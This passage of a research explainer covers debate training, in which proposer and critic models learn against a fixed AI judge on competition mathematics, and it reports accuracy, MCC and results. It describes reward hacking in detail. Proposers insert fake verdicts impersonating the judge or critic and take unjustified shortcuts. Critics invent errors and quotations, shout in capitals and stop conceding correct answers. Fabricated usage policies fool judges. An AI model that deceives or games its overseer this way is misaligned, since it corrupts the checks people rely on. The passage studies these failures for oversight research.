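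The invented figures below are for 100 answers, 80 of which are right.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC | Extra reward for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before training | 80% | 30% | 78% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Judge facing a harsh critic | 20% | 2% | 36% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Judge fooled by the proposer | 98% | 98% | 79% | 0 | 0 |

The harsh critic cuts the judge's accuracy by more than half, but right answers still get more reward than wrong ones. The judge fooled by the proposer is slightly more accurate than it was at the start, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 and its verdicts no longer give the proposer a useful training signal. Even a positive MCC doesn't guarantee that training will favor right answers, because a rare trick can get more reward than a right answer even when wrong answers get less on average.

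The experiment is only an early sign that debate training can work. The published curves come from one random seed, and the team spent more effort refining the debate prompts than the prompts for the version without a critic. When Qwen3-30B-A3B also served as the judge, debate had no clear advantage, because that judge could already classify nearly all the initial solutions correctly.

### Competition mathematics with a stronger judge

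Kenton and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of debate training, using a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both proposer and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the mathematics problems. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

After reading the solution and the critique, the judge ruled eight separate times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six favourable verdicts gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Every problem had a reference answer, but the researchers used these answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that trained directly on them.

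Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The proposer's accuracy rose at first, then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Using the unrounded figures, debate closed

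(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the reference answers. This percentage is imprecise because both differences are small. There was only one run with reference answers, and if it had peaked one point higher, the figure would have been 37%. Kenton and colleagues give debate a 99.87% probability of having the higher peak of the two judge-based methods, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

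They consider the lack of a later decline more important than the two-point difference. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so can't know the best time to stop training. Reward doesn't help, because it keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall.

Some of the delay in hacking may have come from slower learning. Training two roles at once was less stable, so the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. These changes could have slowed hacking even if the critic had no effect. However, when the researchers matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, neither showed clear progress after about 40% of training. This is some evidence against the slower-learning explanation, because it suggests the debaters were not still improving toward a later peak.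 A baseline with the same slower settings would be a better test.

### What the proposer and critic learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write made-up verdicts into its solutions, posing as the judge or as the critic (called Bob in the prompts). It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

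In one problem, nine letters arrive in numerical order, each going on top of a pile, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The proposer assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch, so it counted only the ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remained, giving 2⁷ = 128. It also wrote "Bob can't find flaws" in support of its answer, although that run had no critic. The judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

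But letter 9 may have been typed before lunch, or it may arrive at any point during the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, one with letter 9 already typed and k + 1 positions for it otherwise. Summing over all choices of the remaining letters gives 704.

Late in debate training, the imaginary verdicts did not appear, but the proposer still took unjustified shortcuts, which critics sometimes exposed well. In one debate, the proposer found a minimum by assuming that a cubic equation had three positive roots. The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that the equation had only one real root at the claimed minimum, and the judge rejected the answer.

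The critic also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Some prompts told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because it got no reward for conceding. Critics with a different prompt, asking for the strongest case against the solution, ended up behaving the same way.

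In another experiment, reward also overrode the prompt, which instructed the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. The proposer obeyed at first, sometimes so clumsily that it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. After training, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a normally prompted proposer, with or without a critic. According to Kenton and colleagues, this happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win than following the instruction.

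Unlike the ordinary critic, a critic instructed to mislead the judge kept inventing errors throughout training when the judge was weakened, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The proposer still reached roughly the same accuracy as with an ordinary critic. These experiments are a mild test of misalignment, since a model may abandon a prompt more readily than a goal it acquired in earlier training.

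### Keeping the critic under control

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks until it won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong solutions get almost the same reward, so the proposer has little to learn from. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. They think models will probably hack the judge without such measures.

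The 150-word limit keeps the critic from fully explaining some errors. Even with the limit, the critic still used bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In their commentary on the work, Kenton and colleagues accept some of this behaviour because they discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the truth. They are less comfortable with its empty rhetoric, which might crowd out substantive objections.

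A rebuttal can also restrain the critic. Further rounds of debate had mostly made little difference with prompted models, and in this experiment a rebuttal gave no advantage with the standard judge either. It did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's MCC held up best with a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone and worst with neither, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training on the weakened judge with a rebuttal produced almost the same accuracy as training on the standard judge with a critique alone.

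The transcripts suggest a reason. When the critic had the last word before a weakened judge, it often made up quotations or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. A judge who writes only a few words is unlikely to check such claims, but the proposer can contradict them in a rebuttal. The rebuttals also contained accusations and words in capitals, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

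The researchers also tried simpler remedies. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than asking it about one. Making the proposer number its steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary debates, a critic that was kept fixed during training worked no better than having no critic, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer.

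That conclusion conflicts with the best-of-N experiments, where a prompted critic worked about as well as an optimised one. One possible explanation is that choosing among 20 solutions puts too little pressure on the proposer to produce arguments that defeat a fixed critic, whereas a long training run gives it time to find them. Nobody has yet compared fixed and trained critics over the same long run with the same models.

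A critic trained on reference answers learned fairly well to classify solutions as right or wrong, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.

### Why the two reinforcement-learning experiments differ

Debate made the judge less reliable in the MATH experiment but protected it in the Gemini experiment. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems, and good judges could already spot most of its mistakes. They think this is why the other team limited its models to 768 tokens of reasoning, which made the proposer artificially weak. The Gemini models had more to learn about solving problems and criticising solutions, so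 they could still earn more reward by honestly improving.

The models and training methods also differed. Llama 3.1 8B was a much weaker judge than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and was apparently swayed by emotional language. Qwen, a stronger judge, also began to reject more correct answers when it judged its own copies on MATH, though more slowly. Kenton and colleagues updated all of their model's parameters, which they list among the differences between the experiments.

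Limits on the critic probably matter at least as much as the difficulty of the task. In both experiments, an unrestrained critic learned to exploit the judge. The Gemini experiment, which was more successful, used hard problems, but its critic still exploited the judge until the researchers restricted the length of its critiques. In the MATH experiment, each critique could run to several hundred words. Repeating that experiment with a 100-word limit, or with a final rebuttal from the proposer, would directly test whether such limits help.

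The proposer improved in both experiments, which is enough for a developer who will use only its answers. A developer who also wants the judge to check answers in deployment would be much worse off with the MATH judge, which had come to reject many correct answers during training.

Mathematics problems have answer keys, so researchers could see when higher reward stopped meaning better answers. For tasks without answer keys, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a small judge and measuring progress with a more powerful one that isn't used in training. The risk is that the more powerful judge may also be fooled. Liu and colleagues found fabricated usage policies that fooled both the larger model that the training judge had learned from and GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training.
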